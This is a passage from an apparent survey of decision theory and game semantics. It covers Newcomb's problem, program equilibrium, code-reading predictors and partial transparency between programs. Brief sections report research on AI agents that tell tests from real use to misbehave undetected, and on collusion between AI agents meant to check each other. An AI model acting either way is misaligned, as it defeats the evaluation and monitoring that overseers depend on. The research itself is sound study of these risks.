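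### Too many counter-strategies to store

Even an agent with perfect protection for its memory and code has only so much of each. Suppose agent and environment exchange one bit each per round, and the agent moves first. There are 2ᵏ possible sequences of k actions, and a deterministic counter-strategy must specify a response to each sequence of every length up to k. That takes

2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 bits.

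For ten rounds this is 2,046 bits, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ counter-strategies. For forty rounds, a single counter-strategy takes about 2.2 trillion bits, or 275 gigabytes. Some have much shorter descriptions, but most do not, because there are far fewer short descriptions than counter-strategies. An agent with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if n is smaller than the number of bits above, it can't have a different state for each counter-strategy.

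An agent could give all counter-strategies equal weight without storing them, by expecting 0 and 1 with equal chances every time. But it would never learn, because each round brings a longer sequence of actions, and under equal weights the earlier responses carry no information about the response to the new sequence. To learn, the agent has to favour some hypotheses over others. AIXI favours short programs and has unlimited computing power to test them, whereas an agent with limited resources must leave some programs out.

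An agent of limited size can consider only some hypotheses about its environment, and the true one is probably not among them, because the environment contains the agent and much else. The laws of a large world might fit in a short program, but a complete simulation of that world would have to include the agent's own calculations, among them the simulation itself. If the true hypothesis is missing, more evidence may only make the agent confident in a false one. For example, if someone opens a window and the room stays cold, a heater controller that considers only "the heater works" and "the heater is broken" may conclude that the heater is broken.

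The oracle-based version of AIXI also has unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter think it is unclear how that agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

Limited size is a problem for agents that try to learn which environment they are in, but a guarantee doesn't always require learning this. In the game with twelve matches, Player can beat every counter-strategy with a simple rule, without storing any of them. Where no such rule exists, a small agent can use hypotheses that describe only part of the environment and prepare for the worst in the rest.

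## Predictors that foresee a move or run a copy of the agent

An environment much larger than the agent may be able to predict it. Interaction games can already express two kinds of predictor. One sees the agent's move before responding to it, and the other runs the agent's program to find out what the move will be. In both cases the prediction becomes an ordinary exchange of moves.

### Putting the prediction after the choice

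The simplest way to model Newcomb's predictor is to let the agent move first. Opponent asks which boxes the agent wants, Player answers "one" or "both", and Opponent then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. An accurate predictor is the counter-strategy that fills the box after "one" and leaves it empty after "both". This counter-strategy works for every agent and gives the right payoffs, $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

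Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, trace the whole dispute to a choice of this kind. Let y be the agent's choice and g the prediction. There are two ways to split their joint probability:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)  or  P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g).

In the first version, the agent sets P(y) and the predictor sets P(g | y), so the prediction responds to the choice and one-boxing is better. In the second, the predictor sets P(g) and the agent sets P(y | g), which must be the same for every g because the agent can't see the prediction. Two-boxing then adds $1,000 whatever g is.

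The two versions are incompatible. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent sometimes makes each choice. The predictor then predicts one-boxing in a fraction α of the cases where the agent one-boxes, and in a fraction 1 − α of the cases where it two-boxes. If choice and prediction were independent, these fractions would be equal, so α would have to be ½. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question has no answer until someone specifies which game the agent and predictor are playing. Their proof makes an exception for an agent that always chooses the same way, as a deterministic program does. Both descriptions can hold for such an agent, and Wolpert and Benford note that one-boxing then pays more.

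They also point out that their mathematics contains no time variable, so it would be the same if the predictor watched the choice instead of predicting it. This is true of the payoffs, but the reordered game wrongly turns the logical dependence of the box's contents on the choice into a causal one. Suppose a bystander forces a committed one-boxer to take both boxes at the last moment. In Newcomb's story the opaque box is already full, so the agent leaves with $1,001,000. In the reordered game, Opponent sees "both" and leaves the box empty, so the agent leaves with $1,000.

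Reordering also fails in counterfactual mugging if the coin lands heads, because Omega must then respond to a choice that the agent never makes. And it cannot represent a predictor that shows the agent its prediction before the agent chooses.

### Lookahead and prophecy variables

Researchers in verification, the mathematical checking of systems against specifications, also give players foresight. In a delay game, one player sees some of the other's moves in advance. In *Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023), a lookahead of k means that the first player opens with k + 1 moves, the second replies with one, and each then makes one move per round. *Finite-state Strategies in Delay Games* (2017) uses the example of a player whose first move must match the opponent's third. This is impossible without lookahead, but easy with a lookahead of two.

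Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's boxes every day, and the predictor must fill each box the day before. A lookahead of one is enough for perfect prediction. The agent has to commit to each choice before it sees the matching prediction, as it should when the box is opaque.

If a finite automaton can check a game's winning condition, there is a finite lookahead beyond which more foresight doesn't help a player win, as Zimmermann (2020) recounts in *Approximating the Minimal Lookahead Needed to Win Infinite Games*. Klein and Zimmermann (2014), in *How Much Lookahead is Needed to Win Infinite Games?*, lowered the bound on this lookahead from doubly exponential to exponential and showed that some games need an exponential lookahead.

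A prophecy variable provides foresight without changing the order of moves. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) uses prophecy variables to check requirements of the form "for every trace π there is a trace π′ such that …". Two players build the traces step by step, one choosing π and the other π′. In the paper's smallest example, π′ must always show what π will show one step later. A suitable π′ exists for every π, yet the player building π′ loses because the other player can always make the next step of π differ from what π′ just showed. The losing player can win if a prophecy provides one bit per step, in this example whether a certain signal will be on in π at the next step. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that a finite number of such bits always suffices for finite systems and requirements of this form. *Prophecies all the Way* (2025) extends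 the method to more complicated requirements and describes a prophecy as a binding commitment about the other player's future moves.

*Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017) explains the construction, which involves no real forecast, using a system that sends integers. The variable p takes an arbitrary integer value, and the system may then send only that integer. Since p could have been any integer, the system can still do everything it could do before p was added.

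For Newcomb's problem, this would mean letting the predictor guess freely and removing every play in which the guess is wrong. Each deterministic agent then has exactly one play left, with the right payoff and order of events. But a game has no rule for discarding wrong guesses. If the predictor guesses "both" and "both" is then the only legal answer, a one-boxer has no legal answer to give and gets stuck. The modeller has to remove that play from outside the game, knowing which agent is playing.

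### Using a component more than once

A predictor that runs the agent's program doesn't need foresight, but the world has to use the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the act. The basic games don't allow this because, as Abramsky explains, exchanging moves with an input irreversibly changes its state.

Linear logic has an operation, the exponential !A, for inputs that can be used repeatedly. *Imperative Programs as Proofs via Game Semantics* defines the game !A as infinitely many numbered copies of A. Only Opponent can open a new copy or switch between copies. Abramsky and colleagues describe their version as an infinite tensor power, roughly A ⊗ A ⊗ A ⊗ ….

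Any strategy σ on A yields a strategy σ† on !A, which plays σ separately in each copy of A. Logicians call this step promotion. As *A Game-Semantic Model of Computation, Revisited* (2018) describes, Opponent's last move determines which copy is active, and σ† replies there as σ would, regardless of what happened in the other copies.

### Newcomb's problem as a program with two calls

Let A be the game in which Opponent asks "boxes?" and Player answers "one" or "both". Newcomb's world is then a short program that takes the agent as its input and returns a sum of money:

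```
prediction = agent("boxes?")
opaque     = 1,000,000 if prediction is "one", otherwise 0
choice     = agent("boxes?")
return opaque if choice is "one", otherwise opaque + 1,000
```

In game terms, the program is a strategy on !A ⊸ M, where M is a game for requesting and returning a sum of money. The program's result depends on the two answers.

| Answer to the first call | Answer to the second call | Payoff |
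|---|---|---|
| one | one | $1,000,000 |
| one | both | $1,001,000 |
| both | one | $0 |
| both | both | $1,000 |

Composing the program with σ† gives the agent's payoff. σ gives the same answer in both calls, so the two mixed rows never occur. The payoff is $1,000,000 if σ answers "one" and $1,000 if it answers "both". Replacing "one" with "cooperate" and "both" with "defect" makes the table describe the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where the first call is the other twin's decision.

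Here the world contains no particular agent, so replacing σ changes both the prediction and the act. A counter-strategy that contained its own copy of σ would still predict σ after another agent had replaced it. The two calls give matching answers because the modeller has put the same strategy in both places, and no message passes from the first call to the second.

This model also passes the tests that the reordered game failed. If a bystander overrides a one-boxer's second answer, the opaque box stays full and the payoff is $1,001,000. Counterfactual mugging needs only one call per run, which returns whether the agent would pay $100 after tails. The world makes this call whichever way the coin lands. After tails, the world collects the money, and after heads, it uses the answer to decide whether to pay the agent $10,000. An agent that pays therefore averages $4,950, as before.

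Interaction games also distinguish Newcomb's problem from the case of the parasite that makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. The infection does not result from a call to the agent's program, so replacing a strategy of petting the kitten with one of not petting it doesn't change the infection. Cartesian frames need extra information to separate the two cases. In an interaction game, the calls in the world program supply it, although the modeller still has to know where to put them.

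### Changing both calls or only one

A one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree on every line of the program and still disagree about what to do, because they compare different rows of the table.

If the agent's answer changes in both calls, the comparison is between the first row and the last, and answering "one" earns $999,000 more. If only the second answer changes, the comparison is between rows with the same first answer, and answering "both" earns $1,000 more, whatever the first answer was.

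Economists call a change to only one answer a unilateral deviation, which is the kind of change used to test for a Nash equilibrium. If the two calls belong to separate players, the first player's answer counts as fixed when the second player decides. Causal decision theory makes the same comparison for a single agent. As Elga notes in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021), the theory's defenders compare options while holding fixed their opinions about anything they can't influence.

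Changing only one answer gives a row that no deterministic strategy without memory can produce. Elga makes this difficulty precise with a proof. Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that an agent thinks more likely true than not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, implies that the agent raises a hand today. The agent can influence neither D nor H, so a causal decision theorist would want to keep the probabilities of both fixed when comparing the options. If the hand goes up, D can be true only if H is, so P(D) ≤ P(H). If the hand stays down, D can be true only if H is false, so P(D) ≤ 1 − P(H). Adding the two inequalities gives P(D) ≤ ½, which contradicts the assumption that D is more likely true than not.

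The same reasoning applies to the two calls. Let D be the proposition that both calls correctly run the same deterministic program on the same input, and let H be the proposition that the first answer was "one". An agent that is more than 50% confident in D can't keep the probabilities of D and H both fixed while it compares the two possible second answers. Elga mentions several ways causal decision theorists could respond, including denying that such cases are genuine decisions.

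### When the two answers differ

An agent with memory can produce the mixed rows. A program that counts its calls could answer "one" the first time and "both" the second, and collect $1,001,000. The numbered-copies version of !A allows this. *Imperative Programs as Proofs via Game Semantics* uses that version to model a memory cell, which returns "false" when first read and "true" after someone has written "true" to it.

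Abramsky and Jagadeesan sketch another exponential that rules it out. Opponent returns to an earlier point in the play instead of opening a new copy, and either makes a different move or repeats the old one. Player must give the same reply whenever the history is the same. This version suits a predictor that restores the agent from a saved copy before each call, while the numbered copies suit a predictor whose calls leave traces in the agent's memory.

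Private randomness can also separate the two answers. If the agent says "one" with probability p, drawing afresh each time, the answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only one half when p = ½. Its average payoff is

$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p),

so always answering "one" is still best. The average would be the same if both calls used the same random draw, because the payoff is a sum of one amount that depends on the first answer and another that depends on the second.

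Real predictors may use only a rough model of the agent. A mix of simulation and guessing can represent this. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that tosses a coin. After tails it simulates the agent, and after heads it decides at random whether to fill the box. It is right 75% of the time, so one-boxers average $750,000 and two-boxers average $251,000. To be right 99% of the time, it would have to simulate the agent in 98% of cases.

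Such a mixture gets the averages right, but it treats every error as random. A rough model might always be wrong about the same agents, such as those that compute for longer than it does. Replacing σ in the calls would then give the wrong prediction for those agents, so the modeller must separately describe how the rough model depends on the agent.

### An agent that may be inside the simulation

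The simulated call and the real call begin with the same request. An agent that could tell them apart would answer "one" in the simulation and "both" outside it, so the predictor has good reason to make them look identical. The agent then doesn't know whether its answer will determine what goes in the box or which boxes it takes.

This gives causal decision theorists a reason to one-box. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely to be in either call. If it is in the simulation, answering "one" causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. If it is outside, answering "one" costs $1,000. On average, one-boxing is better by

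½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

A credence of 0.1% in being the simulation is just enough, since the break-even point is 1 in 1,001. The argument also depends on the simulated agent caring about the money that the real one will receive. Here the agent's decision changes only one answer, though the agent doesn't know which, whereas in Yudkowsky and Soares's theory it determines both.

Cooper and colleagues ask when a causal decision theorist with suitable beliefs about where it is can endorse the policy that does best on average, as judged before the prediction. These beliefs need care in the case of the coin-tossing predictor, where the agent faces the boxes once after heads and twice after tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure, since someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss. "Halfers" keep the probability of heads at ½, which makes the probability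 of being the simulation ¼. "Thirders" weight each situation by how often it occurs on average, which makes that probability ⅓.

One-boxing is better either way, but the thirder's advantage from answering "one" on a call, multiplied by the average number of calls, equals the difference between the two policies' average payoffs. Here, $332,667 times 1.5 calls gives $499,000. In the original problem, two calls at $499,500 each give $999,000. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version in 1997. If all the dependence comes from exact copies, the best policy is always one that a causal decision theorist with thirder beliefs can endorse.

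To go beyond exact copies, Cooper and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can explain this formula by imagining that Theodora simulates her three times before each decision, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she assigns a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation.

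She can endorse a policy if she has no reason to change any single decision while she expects to follow the policy in the others. The best policy always meets this condition, but others may meet it too, much as a game can have several Nash equilibria. Here she can endorse the best policy, which is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, but she can also endorse always defecting, and even the worst policy, which is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36.

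An exact model of this kind exists only if F can be written as a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities with no negative coefficients. If F is merely continuous, increasingly many simulations can approximate it, and some sequence of endorsed policies approaches the best ones. If F is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues assign beliefs directly, without a full simulation model, and the best policy is again endorsed. All these results assume that the simulated or predicted agents randomise independently each time they act, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary.

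The approach can fail when the dependence is discontinuous. For example, a predictor might fill the box only for agents certain to one-box, so the slightest chance of two-boxing leaves it empty. Cooper and colleagues construct a discontinuous problem with only one best policy, which a causal decision theorist can't endorse under any reasonable beliefs about where it is. Beliefs are reasonable, roughly, if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy that might exist and none to being in situations that can't arise.

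They also suggest that an agent might identify with an accurate prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation, since the prediction behaves as the agent does. This is harder to accept if the predictor uses, say, a DNA test, because nothing in the test makes a decision.

### Behavioural twins

The world program receives only answers from the agent, so it returns the same payoff for any two programs with the same strategy, however differently they are written. Abramsky calls this kind of semantics "syntax-free". The two-call model still applies when a predictor runs a version of the agent translated into another programming language. It also applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that share no code, provided that the same change of strategy would affect both.

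That proviso is necessary because strategies can be equal by coincidence. Suppose the predictor is a broken machine that always outputs "one", and the agent happens to be a one-boxer. The machine and the agent have the same strategy, so a model with two calls gives the correct payoff of $1,000,000. But if a two-boxer replaced the agent, the machine would still fill the box and the two-boxer would receive $1,001,000, whereas the two-call model gives $1,000. The right model has one call and a constant. Because the machine and the original agent have identical strategies, the modeller has to choose between these models by finding out what the predictor consults. If the predictor reads the agent's text instead of running it, even agents that behave identically may receive different predictions.

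## Predictors that read the agent's program

A predictor can learn more from an agent's program than from the agent's answers. Running the program shows what the agent does with particular inputs. The program's text also shows how the agent reaches its answers, how many steps it needs and what comments its programmers left. Some of this information doesn't help to predict the agent, but a predictor may respond to it anyway.

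A predictor that has the text of a program can run it one step at a time. The function "parallel or" shows why this matters. It takes two truth values and returns true as soon as either is true, even if the other never arrives. Gordon Plotkin proved in 1977 that it can't be written in PCF. But a program that has the text of both inputs can alternate between them, running one step of each, and return true once either has finished with that value, as Kavvos (2021) explains in *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb Axiom*. Newcomb's predictor could similarly simulate the agent for a million steps and, if there is still no answer, guess, whereas a predictor that could only call the agent might wait forever.

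### Program equilibrium and CliqueBot

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for games between programs that read each other. Two designers each submit a program to play a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives the other's text and outputs an action. If the programs are p and q, and ⌜p⌝ and ⌜q⌝ are their texts, then the two actions are

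p(⌜q⌝)  and  q(⌜p⌝).

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither designer could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) allows only programs that halt when given each other's text, so both always produce an action. The idea also applies to human institutions. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives the example of a company that reads another company's bylaws.

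The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two CliqueBots receive $1,000,000 each. If one designer switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the designer who switched gets at most $1,000. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium.

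The usual test for an equilibrium holds the other player's action fixed. Here it fixes only the other player's program, which may act differently when it reads a different text from its opponent. The dependence between the two actions is causal, because each program receives the other's text before it acts.

### Two programs with one strategy

CliqueBot's rule depends on details of its opponent's text that the opponent's strategy doesn't determine. Let c be CliqueBot's text, and let K be a program that also cooperates only with opponents whose text is c, but whose own text has an extra comment line. CliqueBot and K respond in the same way to every text they could receive, so they have the same strategy. But CliqueBot cooperates when it reads c and defects when it reads K's text. A function of the opponent's strategy would return the same action in both cases, so no such function describes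 how CliqueBot treats its opponents.

Because of this difference, when the two programs meet, K reads c and cooperates, while CliqueBot reads an unfamiliar text and defects. CliqueBot receives $1,001,000 and K receives nothing.

A model that represents every program by its strategy gives CliqueBot and K the same representation before play begins, so it can't express CliqueBot's rule. Calling the agent more times doesn't help, because both programs give the same answer to each call. Fully abstract models are designed to treat such programs as identical.

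CliqueBot's rule is also impractical. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it "a poor citizen" because it refuses to cooperate with a program that does the same thing but is formatted differently or written in another language. One extra space in the opponent's code is enough to make CliqueBot refuse. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that base their choice on what the opponent does, for instance by searching for a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

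### Passing the text as a move

A modeller can repair the game by making text a kind of data. The new game has the same structure as the game for natural numbers. Opponent requests a program's text, and Player answers with one of the possible texts. CliqueBot and K give different answers, so their strategies differ, and a predictor can respond to them differently.

This game alone would permit fraud, because a player could send the text c and then run a program that always defects. Program equilibrium excludes this by using each submitted text twice, once for the opponent to read and once to run. The same approach works for Newcomb's problem if the world receives the agent's text as its input:

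```
prediction = inspect(text)
opaque     = 1,000,000 if prediction is "one", otherwise 0
choice     = run(text, "boxes?")
return opaque if choice is "one", otherwise opaque + 1,000
```

If *inspect* only runs the text, this is the program with two calls again. But *inspect* could instead search for the comment "this agent takes one box". A two-boxer that includes the comment would then receive $1,001,000, and a one-boxer without it would receive nothing. When Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing, they assume a predictor that responds only to which boxes the agent will take.

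If a predictor reads the agent's program and is always right, it makes the same prediction for any two agents with the same strategy, because they take the same boxes. The two-call model then gives the right payoffs. The program's text matters only if the program reading it can be wrong or responds to something other than behaviour, as CliqueBot does.

### Code as a type

Kavvos builds the distinction between running a program and reading it into a programming language. The language, Intensional PCF, adds a type □A to PCF, which means "code of type A". If M is a program of type A, then box M is its code. The operation *eval* turns code into a running program, and *quote* turns code into code for that code:

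eval : □A → A  and  quote : □A → □□A.

No general operation converts A to □A, because a box may contain only code, not values the program received while running. A modeller who gives the predictor an input of type A therefore lets it use the agent but not read it, whereas an input of type □A lets it do both.

Operations on code can be "finer than equality", meaning that they can give different results for programs that are equal in the ordinary sense. For example, a test called *is-app* checks whether a piece of code has the form of one program applied to another. Murdoch Gabbay and Aleksandar Nanevski had earlier tried to add this test to a similar language, but Kavvos found that it could return both true and false for the same expression. Suppose the code is a placeholder u that the program will later replace with an application. The test returns false if it runs before the replacement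 and true if it runs after. Kavvos therefore allows such operations only on code without placeholders, and proves that the order of steps then can't lead to conflicting results.

The price is a familiar rule of reasoning. If M and N are equal, one can normally replace M with N anywhere. In Intensional PCF this fails inside a box, so M = N does not imply

box M = box N.

For example, a program that adds 2 and 2 equals the program 4, but *is-app* returns true for the first and false for the second. Equal programs can still replace each other outside boxes. In a language without this separation, reading code can make such replacement almost useless. Mitchell Wand proved in 1998 that with even a mild form of unrestricted access to code, two programs are observationally equivalent only if they are identical apart from the names of their bound variables.

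Engineers often replace a program with another that behaves the same way, as when a compiler rewrites code to run faster or when they swap one component for an equivalent one. If other agents read the code, either change can affect how they act, and an agent might lose a CliqueBot's cooperation after an update. A guarantee against every counter-strategy still holds after the change, because it covers whatever the reader does in response, but a claim about how well the agent does against a particular reader may no longer hold.

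### How a program can contain its own text

CliqueBot compares its opponent's text with its own, so it needs access to its own text. The simplest way to get it is to open the file that contains the program, but this relies on the surrounding system to supply the right file. *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) also describes a method that avoids this reliance. The program contains a template, which is a copy of everything in the program except the template itself, with a gap where the template belongs. The program produces its full text by putting a quoted copy of the template into the gap.

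The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can always obtain its own text in some such way. For every program f that takes code as input, there is a program u that does what f does when given u's text:

u = f(⌜u⌝).

For CliqueBot, f is the program that compares a given text with the opponent's. Kavvos calls this "intensional recursion" and makes it a basic operation of the language. Ordinary recursion lets a program call itself, and intensional recursion also lets it inspect or copy its own code. Kavvos's example is a computer virus, which needs its own code to insert into other files.

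Types make self-reference harder to write down. A template is a text with a gap that must hold another template, so a straightforward description of its type never ends. Gross and colleagues avoid this by packaging the template with a label for its type, so the type no longer appears in the description of the gap. The program checks the label when it opens the package.

They also define a type for programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program takes as input its own code and its opponent's, both of which are code for programs of this type. It outputs a logical statement that is true if and only if the program cooperates. A program that always defects outputs a contradiction. A computer can check that these definitions are consistent, but the programs would need a further step to choose an action, such as a limited search for a proof of the statement.

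A predictor that can read code can't always run it. Gross and colleagues use Löb's theorem, a result about provability, to show that some languages in which every program halts can't contain an interpreter for all their own code. Kavvos's language has such an interpreter, *eval*, but also allows programs that run forever.

### Between a black box and an open text

Real agents often have partial access to each other. Duclaux and colleagues mention a deployed AI model that answers queries without revealing its weights, and agents that know only that they come from the same model family. Earlier researchers studied agents that are "translucent" to each other, and programs that receive a single number for how similar they are.

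Duclaux and colleagues start from a finite set Σ of permitted programs. A transparency map τ assigns each program π a probability distribution τ(π) over Σ, which the opponent receives as its belief about which program it is facing. Under full transparency, τ(π) gives probability 1 to π, which is equivalent to showing the opponent the program's text. With no transparency, τ(π) is the same for every π, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game.

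Between these extremes, the possible outcomes depend on whether a player can change its behaviour unnoticed. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program it has submitted, any belief it receives and any action it wants to play, some other program would play that action and give the opponent the same belief as before. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria in which neither designer randomises have the same outcomes as the corresponding equilibria of the original game. This is because in any other outcome, a player could switch to a better action and the opponent, whose belief is unchanged, would act as before. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only outcome of these program equilibria is mutual defection.

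For a player to have undetectable deviations in a game with two actions, at least two programs must share each belief. With eight programs, τ can then produce at most four different beliefs. In black-box testing, a predictor sees only an agent's responses to certain test inputs, so the agent can likewise behave differently on every other input without detection. Testing therefore deters misbehaviour only if the agent can't distinguish a test from the real situation. Duclaux and colleagues connect this with the concern that AI systems recognise when they are being evaluated.

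### A machine-checked library of programs

The same paper formalises games between code-reading programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation treats programs as data and gives each one a number that other programs can refer to. The code is about 159,000 lines long and was written over about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the rest. Lean checks the proofs whoever wrote them, so a reader who trusts the underlying logic library needs to examine only ten definitions.

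The formalisation covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with itself. It settles the outcome for 69 pairs. The outcomes for the other nine depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

One of the twelve, DupocTrollBot, cooperates with every program except DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Another program, CIMCIC, acts exactly as DupocBot does against all eight programs in the main experiments. DupocTrollBot still cooperates with CIMCIC because it checks only whether its opponent's text is DupocBot's.

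### Experiments with partial transparency

The experiments use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Of the eight programs, two each play a fixed action, four simulate the opponent against simple test programs, and two search for proofs about what the opponent will do.

Under full transparency, the game has equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with full defection, and one in which both programs cooperate with probability 11/18. Every fully cooperative equilibrium uses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 populations, with randomly chosen starting proportions, reached full cooperation. With DupocTrollBot and a similar program added, 97.5%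 of populations did.

To model partial transparency, they made each program uncertain of its opponent's identity in one of two ways. Behavioural maps spread the program's belief over programs that act like the opponent, and syntactic maps spread it over programs with similar code. A program cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with, so a higher α means more caution. Transparency, t, is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so at t = 0.5 the signal provides 1.5 bits on average.

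The table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution α | Behavioural maps | Syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of the behavioural maps where they kept cycling. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation as a model of collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other, so they think designers should control an agent's access to information about other agents.

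These thresholds depend on how the programs use their beliefs. Whenever t is above 0, both kinds of map give the true opponent the highest probability of the eight, so a program that picked the most likely candidate would identify its opponent every time, even at a transparency of 0.01. All eight programs in the experiments instead add up probabilities and compare the total with α. The results also assume one answer to the open question about proof lengths. Under the other answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but it no longer begins at a single threshold.

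If two programs act alike against every opponent in the library, they produce the same belief under a behavioural map, so swapping them changes nothing for a reader in that library. Under a syntactic map, the swap can change the reader's belief and therefore its action.

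## When the prediction and the action depend on each other

If an agent bases its choice on a prediction of that choice, running or reading its program may not be enough to predict what it will choose. The agent can't do this in Newcomb's original problem, because it chooses without seeing what is in the opaque box. If the box is transparent, the predictor's output becomes part of the agent's input, so the predictor has to predict a choice that can depend on its own prediction.

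### Newcomb's problem with a transparent box

Suppose the agent can see into both boxes and looks at the large one, which used to be opaque, before it chooses. The predictor follows the same rule as before. In the program with two calls, the first call now needs the contents of the box as its input, but the contents depend on the agent's answer:

```
contents = 1,000,000 if agent(contents) is "one", otherwise 0
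```

A computer can't execute this line directly, because it is an equation with "contents" on both sides. The equation may have one solution, two, or none, depending on the agent. A deterministic policy specifies what the agent does when it sees a full box and when it sees an empty one, so there are four policies.

| Policy | On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Outcomes with a correct prediction |
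|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | takes one | takes one | full box, $1,000,000 |
| Always both | takes both | takes both | empty box, $1,000 |
| Conformist | takes one | takes both | full box, $1,000,000, or empty box, $1,000 |
| Contrarian | takes both | takes one | none |

The conformist sees in the box what the predictor expected it to do and does it, so either prediction comes true. The contrarian also sees the prediction but does the opposite, so either prediction turns out wrong, however much computing power the predictor has.

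Many statements of the problem avoid the circle by changing what the predictor has to predict. The predictor fills the box if the agent *would* take one box on seeing it full. Checking this means calling the agent with a fixed input, so there is an answer for any agent that halts. The conformist then finds a full box, and the contrarian finds an empty one and takes it, for $0. But the prediction was about a full box that the contrarian never sees, so the predictor hasn't predicted the contrarian's actual choice. The circle remains for any predictor that has to be right about the actual choice.

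### Only a constant display suits every policy

The trouble with the contrarian isn't specific to boxes. Let w be the function that determines what the agent sees from what it does, and let f be the agent's policy, which determines what it does from what it sees. A display x is consistent with f if

x = w(f(x)),

which makes x a fixed point. Suppose w is not constant, so there are two acts a and b with w(a) ≠ w(b). Let f be the policy "on seeing w(a), do b; on seeing anything else, do a".

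- If the display is w(a), the agent does b, so the display should have been w(b).
- If the display is anything else, the agent does a, so the display should have been w(a).

Neither case is consistent, so this policy has no consistent outcome. If w always gives the same display c, every policy f has exactly one consistent outcome, in which the agent sees c and does f(c). Only a constant display therefore gives every policy a consistent outcome. The opaque box meets this condition because the agent sees the same closed box whatever it is about to do.

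In *Reversible time travel with freedom of choice*, Baumeler, Costa and colleagues (2017) reached the same conclusion about signals to the past. They require that a person in an ordinary region of space can carry out any operation there, even if time loops exist elsewhere. If there is only one such region, what enters it can't depend on what leaves it. In *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent*, Dourdent, Simonov and colleagues (2025) use a single bit that a time machine flips and sends back to illustrate the two ways a loop can go wrong. If the person passes the bit on unchanged, no value is consistent. This is the grandfather paradox, in which an effect prevents its own cause. If the person flips it again, both values are consistent, and nothing determines which one occurs. Any loop that allows the first problem under one policy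 also allows the second under another, just as the contrarian and the conformist both cause problems for the transparent box.

With two agents, at least one must receive an input that the other can't influence. With three, influence can run in a loop. Suppose three agents are arranged in a circle, and each sees one bit and outputs one bit. An agent sees 1 if the agent before it outputs 1 and the agent after it outputs 0, and sees 0 otherwise. Each agent can influence what both of the others see, yet every combination of policies has exactly one consistent outcome. For instance, if all three output whatever they see, they all see 0. Circular dependence is therefore not contradictory in itself, but a single agent that sees a prediction of its own act can't avoid contradiction this way.

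A modeller who keeps the transparent box has to give something up, and could forbid some policies, leave some exchanges without a result, or allow some predictions to be random or wrong. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) mention an earlier proposal in which programs react to each other's outputs and the outcome is whatever fixed point results. They object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the proposal doesn't amount to an algorithm. Researchers have since found several ways to get an outcome in these cases.

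### Least fixed points and deadlock

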